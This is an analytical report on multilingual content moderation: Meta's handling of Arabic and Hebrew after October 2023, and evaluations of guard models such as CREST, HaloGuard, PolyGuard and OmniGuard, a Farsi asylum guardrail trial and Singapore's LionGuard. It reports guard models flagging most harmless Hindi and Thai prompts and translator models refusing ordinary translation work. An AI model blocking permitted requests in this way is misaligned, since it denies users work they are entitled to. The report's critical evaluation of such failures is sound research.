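In September 2023, Meta marked the recommendation to continue work on Hebrew classifiers as complete. In October, the month Hamas attacked Israel, Meta acknowledged internally that it had not been using the Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments because it lacked the data to make it work well enough, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Meta allegedly censors comments with the Palestinian flag emoji on Instagram* (Biddle, 2023). Leaving a poor classifier switched off may well have been sensible, since it could have removed many harmless comments. But it meant that, a few weeks after Meta had declared the work complete, Hebrew comments on Instagram were in much the same position as in 2021.

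Meanwhile, Meta made its automatic filters stricter. It normally hid a comment if its systems assigned a confidence of at least 80% that the comment broke the rules. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren, which cites the Wall Street Journal, Meta lowered this threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East after the attack, and then to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories. If those percentages are accurate probabilities, three out of four comments that score exactly 25% don't break the rules.

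According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, a Meta spokesperson said the company needed a lower threshold in the Palestinian territories to get the same results as in neighbouring areas, because more of the comments there broke the rules. A higher rate of violations can justify a lower threshold. But a classifier that handled Palestinian Arabic badly would also let more violating comments through, and Meta's managers would have seen much the same thing. In that case, lowering the threshold would also hide more harmless comments in the dialect the classifier handled worst. It is unclear from the public evidence which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

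Users also complained to 7amleh that Instagram was hiding comments with a Palestinian flag emoji. Some of the hidden comments that Biddle reviewed contained only emojis, so dialect can hardly have been the cause. At a low threshold, a classifier might hide a harmless comment because it contains a symbol that often appears in hostile ones, although nobody outside Meta has shown that this happened. Meta confirmed that it hid the flag in contexts that violated its rules, but denied having a separate standard for it.

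Meta intended the lower thresholds to be temporary. It had not restored the old ones by 11 December 2023, according to an Oversight Board decision published by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. To limit the harm from mistakes, Meta withheld the usual account penalties when its systems automatically removed a post for matching an item in a bank of prohibited material.

Human Rights Watch documented 1,050 cases that October and November in which Meta removed or suppressed peaceful content about Israel and Palestine. The content supported Palestine in all but one case. Human Rights Watch blamed Meta's heavy reliance on automated tools, among other causes. Its cases came mostly from a public call for evidence, and it warned that they did not necessarily reflect the overall distribution. It also acknowledged that Meta allowed a significant amount of pro-Palestinian expression. Most of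 the cases were in English, so they are weak evidence of how the Arabic classifier performed.

### Measuring accuracy in Hebrew

In August 2024 the Guardian reported on internal Meta documents and an interview with a former employee. The documents described a system in which human experts scored the precision of Meta's enforcement in many languages, including Arabic. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* (2024), which reproduces parts of the article, says Hebrew had no such "policy precision" measure. According to The New Arab's *Documents reveal Meta's bias in moderating Arabic content over Hebrew* (2024), Meta deemed scoring "unfeasible" for some Hebrew decisions because of a lack of translation, and the former employee described Hebrew reviews as "ad hoc".

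Meta responded that it had several systems for measuring accuracy in Hebrew, including evaluations by Hebrew-speaking reviewers and auditors. This is compatible with the documents, since a company can audit decisions in a language without giving it the same score as the others. Without that score, though, it would be unable to compare the two languages properly. And if "policy precision" has its usual meaning, the share of removals that were correct, even a Hebrew score would not have measured the main problem BSR found in Hebrew, which was that violating posts were not removed.

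Another dispute concerned the banks of images, phrases and videos that Meta's systems match against new posts. The former employee claimed that staff had added some images by mistake after 7 October and that there was no process for removing them. Meta said that removing an item was relatively easy.

The documents also covered differences in the rules themselves. Meta removed the phrases "boycott Jewish shops" and "boycott Muslim shops" but allowed "boycott Arab stores". A more accurate classifier would only apply that distinction more consistently.

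In October 2024, twelve civil society groups wrote to Meta. Their letter, ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), acknowledged important improvements but argued that Meta still over-moderated content about Palestine and let inflammatory Hebrew posts spread. The groups asked for the Hebrew classifier's accuracy, precision and recall. A credible estimate of recall, the share of hostile posts the classifier detects, would have given outsiders their first direct measure of what it missed. Meta's final update on BSR's recommendations, fourteen months later, includes none of these figures.

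### Sorting posts by dialect

BSR had recommended that Meta assess whether a dialect-specific Arabic classifier was feasible and desirable. Meta began experimenting with a classifier that recognised which dialect a post was in, so that the post could go to a suitable reviewer. In 2023 Meta marked the recommendation as complete and said it would add dialect recognition to its systems. This arguably met the recommendation, which asked only for an assessment, but it did not produce a hostile speech classifier for Palestinian Arabic.

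Sending posts to the right reviewers took longer. After examining two years of data, Meta concluded that sorting by dialect would make its moderation of the most severe Arabic content more precise. This is the closest Meta has come to publicly confirming that dialect affected its errors, but the conclusion is about routing posts to reviewers, and Meta gave no numbers to go with it. Meta (2024) reported that it had routed Arabic posts better after 7 October and had added resources for moderating Hebrew, but the full system was still unfinished.

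Meta (2025) says it began routing posts by dialect in November 2024, giving priority to moderators who are likely to understand a post's dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors. Routing can correct a classifier's mistake only if a human sees the post, so it can't help when the software removes or hides a post automatically. It could also improve the classifier over time if Meta trains the classifier on these moderators' decisions.

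Meta also loosened its rules on dangerous organisations. In January 2024 it announced that it had replaced its ban on "praise" of them with a narrower ban on "glorification". A separate change allowed more political discussion of them. Meta's changes create concept shift for a classifier, because some posts labelled as violations in the old training data are now acceptable.

The final update, from December 2025, lists 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented, one as in progress and four as needing no further action. The 16 include four that Meta says it had already carried out by September 2022, which were counted separately in earlier updates. They also include some that Meta had only ever committed to implementing in part, such as strengthening the channels through which outside organisations report urgent problems.

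One of the recommendations Meta dropped was to track how common attacks on particular groups are, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts. In 2022 Meta called this difficult to measure and warned of profiling risks; in 2025 it cited limited resources and more urgent policy work. Without such figures, a rise in removals of antisemitic posts could mean either that there are more of them or that Meta is finding a larger share.

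### Language models as moderators

Meta has since begun to replace older classifiers and human reviewers with language models. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that its newer systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. The first figure counts people and the second counts languages, and 80 languages presumably already covered most people online. Still, a model that can process almost any language makes it less likely that a language will have no classifier. The model may still misclassify Palestinian or Hebrew posts, and this is harder to notice than a missing classifier because the model gives every post a label, whether or not the label is right.

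Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, deploys the model only if it consistently does better than the existing methods, and monitors it afterwards. How useful this comparison is for Arabic depends on whether the reviewers know the dialect. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta trains the models on past decisions by human reviewers. BSR thought errors on Palestinian Arabic might have entered the earlier classifiers in the same way. In 2025 the models took over about half of all requests for human review, and Meta plans for them to handle more than 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026.

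Employees have objected to the pace. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that some employees told the Guardian the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they should leave up. Meta disputes that its moderation is failing and says that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. It also says that users can appeal.

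Both accounts could be right. Suppose humans make equally many mistakes in every language, and the models make 14% fewer than humans in 99% of cases but twice as many in the remaining 1%. Relative to humans, the models' total number of mistakes is then

0.99 × 0.86 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.87

which is the advertised 13% reduction. Only figures for each language, and for Arabic each dialect, would show where the models do worse. European law requires large platforms to publish error rates for the EU's official languages, but neither Arabic nor Hebrew is one of them.

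## Guard models for chatbots outside English

A guard model, like the language models Meta now uses for moderation, labels every message, whatever the language. If the guard model was trained mostly on English, only a test in Thai can show how often it mislabels Thai messages.

### From a language model to a guard

To build a guard model, developers start with a language model pretrained on text in many languages. They collect prompts, label each one as harmful or harmless, and fine-tune the model, continuing its training until it predicts these labels well. Most of the labelled prompts are in English. The developers then choose a threshold, the score above which a prompt is classified as harmful.

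*CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) describes a small guard of this kind, built on XLM-R, a model pretrained on unlabelled text in 100 languages. Bansal and Mishra added a final layer that outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and fine-tuned the whole network on Aegis 2.0 and translations of it. Aegis 2.0 is an English collection from Nvidia with about 30,000 labelled training examples.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI, describes a guard that writes its label as text. The guard is built on the language model Qwen3.5 and has versions with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each of its 75 possible labels combines a verdict with a type of content and has its own threshold, so a company can accept more false positives for chemical weapons than for legal advice. Astroware mentions no separate thresholds for different languages. If the guard tends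 to score Hindi prompts higher than English ones, it will therefore flag more harmless prompts in Hindi.

Language models generated most of HaloGuard's 1.26 million prompts. Many harmful prompts have a harmless counterpart on the same topic with much the same vocabulary. For instance, a request for help with arson and a question about how investigators examine a fire can both contain the word "accelerant". These pairs keep the classifier from relying on single words to identify harmful prompts.

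PolyGuard is a multilingual guard from 2025 whose main version has 7 billion parameters. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) introduced OmniGuard, a small classifier that takes another language model's internal representations as input.

| Guard | Languages in its safety training | Languages it met only in tests |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | English and ten other European languages (Czech, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swedish), plus Arabic, Hindi, Thai, Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 36 others in the tests by Verma and colleagues |
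| CREST | Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Filipino, Finnish, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Tamil, Vietnamese | Afrikaans, Galician, Georgian, Hausa, Icelandic, Javanese, Marathi, Pashto, Sinhala, Slovenian, Thai, and also French, Italian and Portuguese |
| OmniGuard | PolyGuard's 17, plus Bengali, Bosnian, Finnish, Greek, Indonesian, Javanese, Maori, Swahili, Tamil, Telugu, Turkish, Vietnamese | 24, including Amharic, Basque, Hebrew, Icelandic, Lao, Marathi, Persian, Ukrainian, Welsh and Zulu |
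| HaloGuard 1.0 | English and 46 others, including Hindi, Thai and seven African languages | None |

A language missing from the safety training may still have been in the pretraining text. XLM-R, for example, was pretrained on Icelandic text before anyone fine-tuned it to recognise harmful prompts.

### Why training in English helps with Thai

In some of its layers, a language model computes similar numbers for a sentence and its translation. If a Thai request for help with a bomb has nearly the same numbers as the same request in English, a guard model that learned from English prompts to classify requests by these numbers will classify both the same way.

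Verma and colleagues measured this similarity with a score for each layer:

U = average similarity of an English sentence to its own translation − average similarity of an English sentence to translations of other sentences

The subtraction matters because a layer may give all sentences similar numbers, which wouldn't help tell them apart. In Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, the score was highest at layer 57 of 81. A classifier that used this layer averaged 73.4% accuracy on four tests of toxic text, compared with 64.4% for layer 10 and 59.1% for the last layer. The last layer may have done worse because the last layers mostly prepare the next word in one particular language.

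Training on a related language can work about as well as training on the language itself. Bansal and Mishra trained one model on Assamese alone and another on Hindi alone. In Assamese, the Assamese model had an average F1 of 84.7% and the Hindi model 83.9%. In Sindhi, the Hindi model did slightly better than a model trained on Sindhi, with 86.1% against 85.6%.

Transfer is weaker for low-resource languages, which have little text for pretraining. Their words appear in too few contexts for the model to place them accurately near their translations. Models trained on these languages also transfer less well to others. Across 15 South Asian languages, the model trained on Hindi averaged 85.6%, compared with 78.0% for the one trained on Sindhi.

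Another cause is tokenization, in which models split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. XLM-R's vocabulary has about 250,000 tokens for 100 languages, and languages with more pretraining text have more whole words in it. A common English word may be a single token, while an Icelandic word with several endings may be split into five, most of which also occur in unrelated words, so the model has to infer the meaning from the combination.

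Bansal and Mishra blame this fragmentation for CREST's results in Icelandic, where the larger version of the guard had its lowest score among the 11 low-resource languages. They do not report how many tokens an Icelandic word takes, so their explanation is plausible but not measured. Fragmentation also limits how much text the guard can read at once. CREST can read 512 tokens at a time, so if a language needs twice as many tokens as English, only half as much text fits.

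### Translating the training data

The most direct fix is to train on translations of the labelled English prompts. PolyGuard's training set has 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. It combines translations of WildGuardMix, an English collection, with people's conversations with chatbots in other languages.

Comparing PolyGuard with WildGuard, an English guard from the developers of that collection, gives a rough idea of the benefit of translation. Verma and colleagues translated English prompts into 52 other languages and tested both guards on them. In low-resource languages, WildGuard's accuracy was 43.5% and PolyGuard's was 79.2%, although PolyGuard had trained on few if any of those languages. Translation does not account for all of the difference, because PolyGuard also trained on the real conversations and started from a different language model.

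Translating training data can cause errors if developers translate only one class. In an early version of HaloGuard, Astroware translated the harmful prompts but not the harmless ones. Nearly all the training text in non-Latin scripts was therefore harmful, and the guard flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence. Astroware now translates each harmful prompt together with its harmless counterpart.

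The translators were language models, which sometimes refused to translate harmful text. One such refusal, in Swahili, got into the training data labelled "harmless". Astroware now filters out refusals, which typically removes 5% to 20% of the harmful prompts in a language and more in low-resource ones. More than a quarter of one model's Yoruba output was too repetitive to use. Astroware also had a second model check that each harmful prompt was still harmful after translation. This checker rejected 29 of 30 accurate Amharic translations, so Astroware switched it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, the languages with the least reliable translations.

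### False positives in Hindi and Thai

Astroware tested HaloGuard on PolyGuard's own test set, PolyGuardPrompts, which covers the same 17 languages and consists mostly of prompts translated from English. In the table, misses are the share of harmful prompts that the guard let through.

| Language | False positives, 0.8B | Misses, 0.8B | F1, 0.8B | False positives, 4B | Misses, 4B | F1, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
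| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 87.1% | 16.1% | 0.3% | 90.3% |
| Ten European languages | 16.2% | 1.0% | 89.8% | 12.7% | 1.3% | 91.6% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 86.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% | 88.6% |
| Arabic | 22.9% | 2.0% | 85.9% | 17.8% | 2.6% | 88.2% |
| Hindi | 68.5% | 5.8% | 66.2% | 60.7% | 9.3% | 67.0% |
| Thai | 62.7% | 8.7% | 66.6% | 52.6% | 12.0% | 68.4% |

Astroware calls the last two groups "Indic" and "Southeast Asian", but its overall averages are only correct if each group contains a single language, and the test set has only one language from each region. The results therefore do not cover Bengali, Tamil, Vietnamese or Indonesian, for which HaloGuard also had training data. They do not include the seven African languages either.

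The small guard flagged about two-thirds of harmless prompts in Hindi and Thai. The F1 of 66% makes this look milder than it is. The figures in the table imply that about 43% of the test prompts are harmful, so a guard that flagged every single prompt would have

F1 = 2 × 0.43 / (1 + 0.43) = 60%

In live traffic, most of the small guard's flags would be false positives. If 1% of 100,000 Hindi prompts were harmful, the guard would flag 942 of the 1,000 harmful ones and about 67,800 of the 99,000 harmless ones.

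F1 also doesn't show whether a guard makes fewer errors of one kind but more of the other. In Thai, the larger guard's F1 is 1.8 points higher than the small one's, and it flagged fewer harmless prompts, but it missed 12.0% of harmful ones, compared with 8.7% for the small guard.

Astroware overstates the effect of language for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic. It compares false positive rates of about 22% in these languages with an English rate of 4.3% from seven other tests. On PolyGuardPrompts, the English rate is 22.1%, so changing the language made hardly any difference. The guard flagged fewer harmless prompts in the European languages than in English.

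Astroware's own figures contradict its claim that a shortage of harmful training examples caused the trouble in Hindi and Thai. Harmful prompts made up 28.7% of the training data for the Indic languages and 30.1% for the Southeast Asian ones. The shares were lower for the East Asian, Arabic-script and European groups, which all did much better. More harmful examples would also tend to make a guard flag more prompts, not fewer. The choice of translator does not explain the results either, because one model translated both the Indic and East Asian prompts, and another translated both the Southeast Asian and European ones. Fragmented words or poor translations in the test might be the cause, but the report does not give enough evidence to tell. A higher threshold for Hindi might help, but the guard would miss more harmful prompts, and a single pair of error rates cannot show how good that trade-off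 would be.

PolyGuardPrompts was also closer to HaloGuard's training data than Astroware suggests. Astroware took 49,550 prompts from WildGuard's training data as style references and difficult examples, and PolyGuardPrompts comes from the same WildGuard collection. Yet Astroware says that its training data and PolyGuardPrompts come from separate English sources.

On this test, the two versions of HaloGuard had average F1 scores of 86.1% and 88.0%, and PolyGuard had 87.1%. Astroware gives no separate error rates for PolyGuard. It compared HaloGuard with guards from Meta, Google, Nvidia and Qwen only on English tests. The average F1 scores of those guards ranged from 70.0% for Google's ShieldGemma to 86.2% for the largest Qwen3Guard.

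### Choosing training languages by cluster

Translating into every language is expensive, and translations into many languages are poor. Bansal and Mishra therefore looked for a small set of training languages that could represent the rest.

1. They translated the same set of prompts into 100 languages.
2. For each language, they averaged the numbers that XLM-R computed for its prompts, which gave one point per language.
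3. A standard algorithm grouped nearby points into eight clusters. One contains Hindi, Tamil, Urdu and most other South Asian languages, and another Spanish, French, Galician and Basque.
4. From each cluster they picked one or two languages with plenty of text, 13 in all, and trained CREST on translations into these.

The table shows how the larger version of CREST performed in English and in 11 low-resource languages not included in its safety training. The average covers six English test sets and their machine translations.

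| Language | Average F1 | Detection rate on RedTeam2k | F1 on JBB-Behaviors | F1 on Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.3% | 70.6% | 78.1% | 85.2% |
| Javanese | 86.3% | 74.8% | 74.9% | 82.2% |
| Slovenian | 86.3% | 71.1% | 74.4% | 84.4% |
| Galician | 86.1% | 69.5% | 77.9% | 83.7% |
| Marathi | 85.6% | 73.4% | 73.4% | 82.6% |
| Georgian | 85.0% | 71.3% | 74.2% | 82.6% |
| Thai | 84.7% | 79.2% | 68.6% | 79.8% |
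| Sinhala | 84.1% | 72.7% | 72.7% | 82.4% |
| Afrikaans | 84.0% | 68.9% | 75.0% | 80.2% |
| Hausa | 83.9% | 78.0% | 71.5% | 78.3% |
| Pashto | 83.7% | 73.0% | 73.7% | 80.5% |
| Icelandic | 82.6% | 69.1% | 74.4% | 78.0% |

By the average, CREST lost less than 4 points in any of these languages, and Bansal and Mishra conclude that the transfer works. But the average is a poor measure. Four of the six test sets, including RedTeam2k, contain only harmful prompts. A guard cannot make a false positive on them, so its precision is always 100%, and F1 depends on the detection rate d alone:

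F1 = 2d / (1 + d), so d = F1 / (2 − F1)

Bansal and Mishra report only F1, so the detection rates in the table are calculated with this formula. A guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 100% on those four sets. If half the prompts in the other two are harmful, its F1 would be 66.7% on each of them and its average would be 88.9%, higher than CREST's in any language, including English.

JBB-Behaviors and Aegis 2.0 contain both harmful and harmless prompts, and CREST did worse on both sets in all 11 languages than in English. In Thai and Hausa, it caught more of the harmful RedTeam2k prompts than it did in English, but its scores on the two mixed sets were 5 to 9 points lower. It probably flagged more prompts of both kinds in these two languages, much as HaloGuard did in Thai.

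The same problem affects the experiment that tested which languages to train on. Bansal and Mishra trained versions of CREST on Hindi, on Chinese and on both.

| Training | Average F1, South Asian languages | Average F1, East and Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Chinese | 82.7% | 85.8% |
| Hindi and Chinese | 87.6% | 87.4% |

A language from the same cluster was the better choice in both regions, though only by 0.8 points in East and Southeast Asia. Training on both languages scored higher still, but the whole gain over the better single language came from the four sets without harmless prompts, and scores on JBB-Behaviors and Aegis 2.0 fell in both regions. The extra language may just have made the guard more likely to flag any prompt.

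It is unclear how much the clusters contributed, because Bansal and Mishra did not train a version on 13 languages chosen at random or on the 13 with the most text. Any varied set of 13 might have done as well.

### Classifying from the chatbot's own representations

A separate guard has to process every message again after, or before, the chatbot does. OmniGuard avoids this by using the numbers that the chatbot's model has already computed. Verma and colleagues took them from layer 57 of Llama 3.3, averaged them over the tokens of a prompt, and trained a small network to predict "harmful" or "harmless". They needed only 2,800 English examples from an earlier Aegis collection, which they translated into the training languages. (They also included English text in artificial encodings.)

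This makes OmniGuard fast. On one set of prompts, it took 0.04 seconds, compared with 4.85 seconds for the next fastest guard and 410 seconds for PolyGuard. But it works only for developers who have access to the chatbot's internal numbers, which rules out most customers of a closed model. Its accuracy also depends on how well the chatbot's model handles the language. In general, OmniGuard was more accurate in languages in which Llama could tell positive sentences from negative ones.

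| Accuracy on translated prompts | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 81.4% | 43.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 82.2% | 75.8% |
| AegisGuard, stricter version (Nvidia) | 88.1% | 76.3% |
| PolyGuard | 94.5% | 79.2% |
| OmniGuard | 88.3% | 85.6% |

PolyGuard was ahead in high-resource languages, and OmniGuard was ahead in low-resource ones. OmniGuard lost less than 3 points there. Llama Guard 3, which officially supports eight languages, lost about 6 points, and WildGuard lost nearly half its accuracy.

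These figures have the same weakness as CREST's average. Verma and colleagues also tested a classifier that flagged almost nothing. It scored close to 0% on five of the seven translated test sets and close to 50% on the other two, so the five must consist of harmful prompts and the two must be half harmless. A guard that flagged everything would average

(5 × 100% + 2 × 50%) / 7 = 85.7%

which is about what OmniGuard scored in low-resource languages. OmniGuard does more than flag everything, since it reached 75% to 77% on the two mixed sets, but the average barely rewards it for that.

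On the mixed sets, moreover, PolyGuard did slightly better, with 78.3% against 76.7% on one and 76.5% against 75.1% on the other. It was also ahead by 2 to 3 points on two collections of posts that people had originally written in Thai and Ukrainian. OmniGuard's accuracy on the Thai posts was 69%, and flagging all of them would have given about 60%. So OmniGuard's lead comes from the tests that cannot show false positives. (The Thai and Ukrainian posts are a harder test in another way too, because their labels mark toxic language, whereas most guards look for harmful requests. Astroware left toxic language out of HaloGuard's tests for this reason.)

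Verma and colleagues also fine-tuned PolyGuard on OmniGuard's training languages, for a fairer comparison. On languages not included in that training, OmniGuard averaged 81.9% and PolyGuard 75.1%. These averages combine 24 real languages with 12 artificial encodings, so the size of the gap on real languages alone is unclear. PolyGuard was again slightly ahead on the two mixed sets.

### Mixed languages and local harms

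Many people mix languages in a message. Someone in Delhi may put English nouns into a Hindi sentence and type the Hindi words in Latin letters. The guard model's tokenizer may split each part into unfamiliar fragments, and the message as a whole resembles neither the English nor the Hindi training data.

Bansal and Mishra tested several guards on CSRT, a set of prompts that switch between languages. All the prompts are harmful, so F1 again gives the detection rate.

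| Guard | Detection rate on mixed-language prompts |
|---|---|
| CREST, small version | 87% |
| CREST, larger version | 86% |
| PolyGuard | 83% |
| PolyGuard, small version | 75% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62% |
| DuoGuard | 36% |

DuoGuard supports 29 languages, more than PolyGuard, so supporting many languages does not guarantee that a guard can handle mixtures of them. CREST's lead may be real, but a guard that flags too much would also do well here, and nobody measured how often these guards flag harmless mixed-language messages. HaloGuard's training data contains no mixed-language translations. Astroware told its translators to write Hindi only in its own script, not in the Latin letters many people use to type it. Astroware lists mixed-language prompts among HaloGuard's limitations.

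Some harms are absent from English training data because they depend on local customs or politics. Bansal and Mishra tested the guards on culture-specific questions from the Cultural Kaleidoscope collection, counting all of them as harmful. The larger CREST flagged 40%, PolyGuard 61% and Llama Guard 3 16%. The questions were apparently in English, since the test included an English-only guard, which flagged 51%. The low scores therefore have little to do with grammar or vocabulary, and better translation would not fix them.

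On IndicSafe, a collection from South Asia, the larger CREST model's F1 was about 3 points lower on the original texts (81.8%) than on their English translations (84.9%).

### A guardrail for asylum seekers, in English and Farsi

Some guards apply a policy that the developer writes in ordinary language instead of a fixed definition of harm. The guard takes the policy and a message as input and predicts whether the message complies. This makes it easier to cover local harms. For an assistant that helps refugees, the policy can prohibit telling political asylum seekers to contact the embassy of the country they fled, advice that a general safety policy would allow. The developer also has to choose which language to write the policy in.

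*Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a Mozilla.ai blog post, reports a trial of three guard models. Roya Pakzad designed the scenarios and policies, and Daniel Nissani developed the software for running the guards. The trial used 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials interviewing them might ask, in English and in a human-checked Farsi translation. Three chatbots (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small) answered all 60 versions. Each guard judged every answer twice, once with the policy in English and once with the same policy in Farsi. A Farsi speaker with experience of refugee issues also scored the answers.

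The two policies mean the same thing, so a guard should give an answer the same verdict under either one. The table shows how many answers got different verdicts. For FlowJudge and Glider, which score on five-point scales, Mozilla.ai counted only differences of at least two points. GPT-5-nano, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, gives only yes-or-no verdicts, and its figures are averages over three runs.

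| Answers by | FlowJudge | Glider | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 60 | 22 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| GPT-4o | 2 of 60 | 24 of 60 | 8 of 60 |
| Mistral Small | 1 of 60 | 32 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

Glider was stricter than the human throughout. With the Farsi policy, its average scores were even lower in five of the six combinations of chatbot and answer language. It also invented reasons more often when the policy or the answer was in Farsi. In one case, it criticised an answer for misusing several terms that the answer did not contain. In another, a guard using the Farsi policy assumed that the user was Syrian, although the question did not mention a nationality.

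FlowJudge gave nearly every answer a high score, which leaves little room for differences and makes it look the most consistent. The human rater gave Mistral Small's answers an average of 3.6 out of 5 in Farsi and 4.1 in English. With the English policy, FlowJudge gave the Farsi answers 4.7 and the English ones 4.2, so a company relying on it would have concluded that the assistant worked better in Farsi.

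GPT-5-nano rejected 29 of the 180 answers with the English policy and 20 with the Farsi one, while the human rejected 7. By the human's standard, at least 22 of the rejections under the English policy and at least 13 under the Farsi policy were therefore false positives. The published totals do not show how many of the human's 7 rejections the guard also made. In some Farsi cases, the guard confused the user's question with the chatbot's answer.

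The trial does not show how much of the inconsistency comes from language, because such a guard can give different verdicts on the same answer even with the same policy. To separate the two effects, Mozilla.ai would have had to run each guard twice with the same policy, count how often the verdict changed, and compare that with how often it changed from English to Farsi. It ran FlowJudge and Glider only once per policy, for lack of time and memory. It ran GPT-5-nano three times, which could provide this baseline, but the post gives only the average. With 30 questions and one human judge, small differences between the guards also mean little.

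Some errors were unrelated to Farsi. When asked how long an Iranian in Milan has to appeal against a rejected asylum claim, the chatbots gave answers of around 15 and 30 days, not always the same in both languages. FlowJudge called such answers factual and fully compliant, although it could not look up the law. Mozilla.ai recommends giving guards access to search and adding to the policy examples in each language and an instruction that the language should not affect the score. It has not yet tested whether these changes help.

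## A moderation classifier built for Singapore English

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, built a moderation classifier specifically for Singapore instead of using one meant for many languages. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) describes the first version, and *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes the second, which trains in about a minute on an ordinary processor. On GovTech's tests, it did much better than the large American moderation services in Singlish, the local form of English. Those tests favour it in several ways, though, so its real advantage is probably smaller.

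### Words that change their meaning in Singapore

Singlish is a creole that mixes English with Malay, Tamil, Mandarin and other Chinese languages such as Hokkien. A single word can mix languages. "Chionging", from a forum post that Foo and Khoo quote, adds the English "-ing" to the Chinese for "rush".

Some words cause concept shift. CECA is a trade agreement between Singapore and India, but in Singlish "ceca" is also a slur for Indians. Singaporeans would recognise a complaint about "ceca" in the office as an attack on Indian colleagues, but readers elsewhere could take it for a remark on trade policy. A glossary in *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) lists "mat", also an ordinary English word, as a sometimes derogatory term for Malays.

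Other errors come from unfamiliar words in comments that should get the same label everywhere. Llama 2, an older Meta model, labelled a comment about taking "po chai pills" on trips as sexual because it misidentified this stomach remedy as a sexual enhancement drug.

### Labels from language models

Foo and Khoo collected 8.9 million comments from 2020 to 2023 on Singaporean sections of Reddit and on Eat-Drink-Man-Woman, a forum notorious for misogynistic and xenophobic posts. Harmful comments were rare, partly because forum moderators often remove the worst, so Foo and Khoo took 69,000 comments from threads with controversial topics or offensive words and another 69,000 from the rest.

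The classifier's developers combined the categories of three foreign moderation services with Singapore's rules for online content. This gave seven kinds of harm: hate, harassment, encouraging public harm (such as organised crime), encouraging self-harm, sexual content, violence, and "toxic" content, which includes anything rude or profane.

Language models then labelled the comments, using these definitions, a list of local slang and some examples. To choose the models, the team labelled 200 difficult comments itself, 143 of them as harmful. Llama 2 labelled nearly all 200 as harmful, so Foo and Khoo dropped it and kept one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They trained the main classifier only on the 72% of comments that all three models labelled the same way.

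As a check, 95 residents of Singapore labelled 11,997 of the comments, with three people per comment. All three agreed on whether a comment was harmful only 53% of the time. When the people all agreed with each other and the models all agreed with each other, the people and the models gave the same answer 94% of the time. But this covers only 3,332 comments, or 28% of those labelled, and they were presumably the easiest. For self-harm, the people and the models agreed 100% of the time, but the models found self-harm in only 82 of the 138,000 comments, so always answering "no" would have matched about as often. Only about eight of the 95 residents were Malay or Indian, although several slurs in the slang list target these groups.

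### The first LionGuard

In LionGuard, an embedding model turns each comment into a list of numbers, and a small linear classifier uses these to score the comment. Foo and Khoo used a free, general-purpose embedding model. Further training on 500,000 unlabelled local comments did not improve it.

The table shows the area under the curve that plots precision against detection rate as the threshold changes. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the prevalence, which was 0.06 for all harms combined. Perspective is a moderation service from Google's Jigsaw unit.

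| Harm | LionGuard | OpenAI | Perspective | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.588 | 0.459 |
| Hate | 0.480 | 0.228 | 0.212 | 0.190 |
| Harassment | 0.413 | 0.081 | 0.126 | – |
| Public harm | 0.491 | – | – | 0.031 |
| Self-harm | 0.507 | 0.488 | – | 0.370 |
| Sexual | 0.485 | 0.230 | – | 0.230 |
| Toxic | 0.827 | – | 0.342 | – |
| Violence | 0.514 | 0.137 | 0.073 | 0.005 |

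At a threshold of 0.5, LionGuard caught 81% of harmful comments with a precision of 63%. OpenAI's service caught 56% with a precision of 74%. For every 100 harmful comments, LionGuard caught 25 more than OpenAI's service but wrongly flagged about 28 more harmless ones.

Some of LionGuard's lead comes from differences in how the classifiers define harm. About 87% of the harmful comments were "toxic", a category that OpenAI's service and Llama Guard did not have. When OpenAI's service passed a rude comment, it may have been correct by its own rules. Definitions can't explain the whole lead, because Perspective does have categories for toxicity and profanity and still did much worse than LionGuard. The scores for the rarer harms are unreliable because the test used 15% of the data, which would include only about 12 comments on self-harm and 15 with harassment.

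### A smaller training set and a new definition of hate

LionGuard 2 was trained on only 26,207 texts. Of these, 20,333 were local comments and 2,098 were local comments that a language model had rewritten as chatbot prompts. The other 3,776 came from English collections.

GovTech chose the labelling models more carefully this time. Six people and six language models labelled the same 50 texts. For each person, GovTech checked whether a model agreed with the other five people at least as well as that person did. Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku did best, and Tan and colleagues kept only the texts on which all three agreed.

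The definition of hate also changed, and now covers traits protected by Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines, which do not include sexual orientation. An attack on gay people therefore counts as an "insult", though it counted as hate under the first LionGuard's rules. A country that writes its own categories can match them to local law, but the classifier will then have the same gaps as the law.

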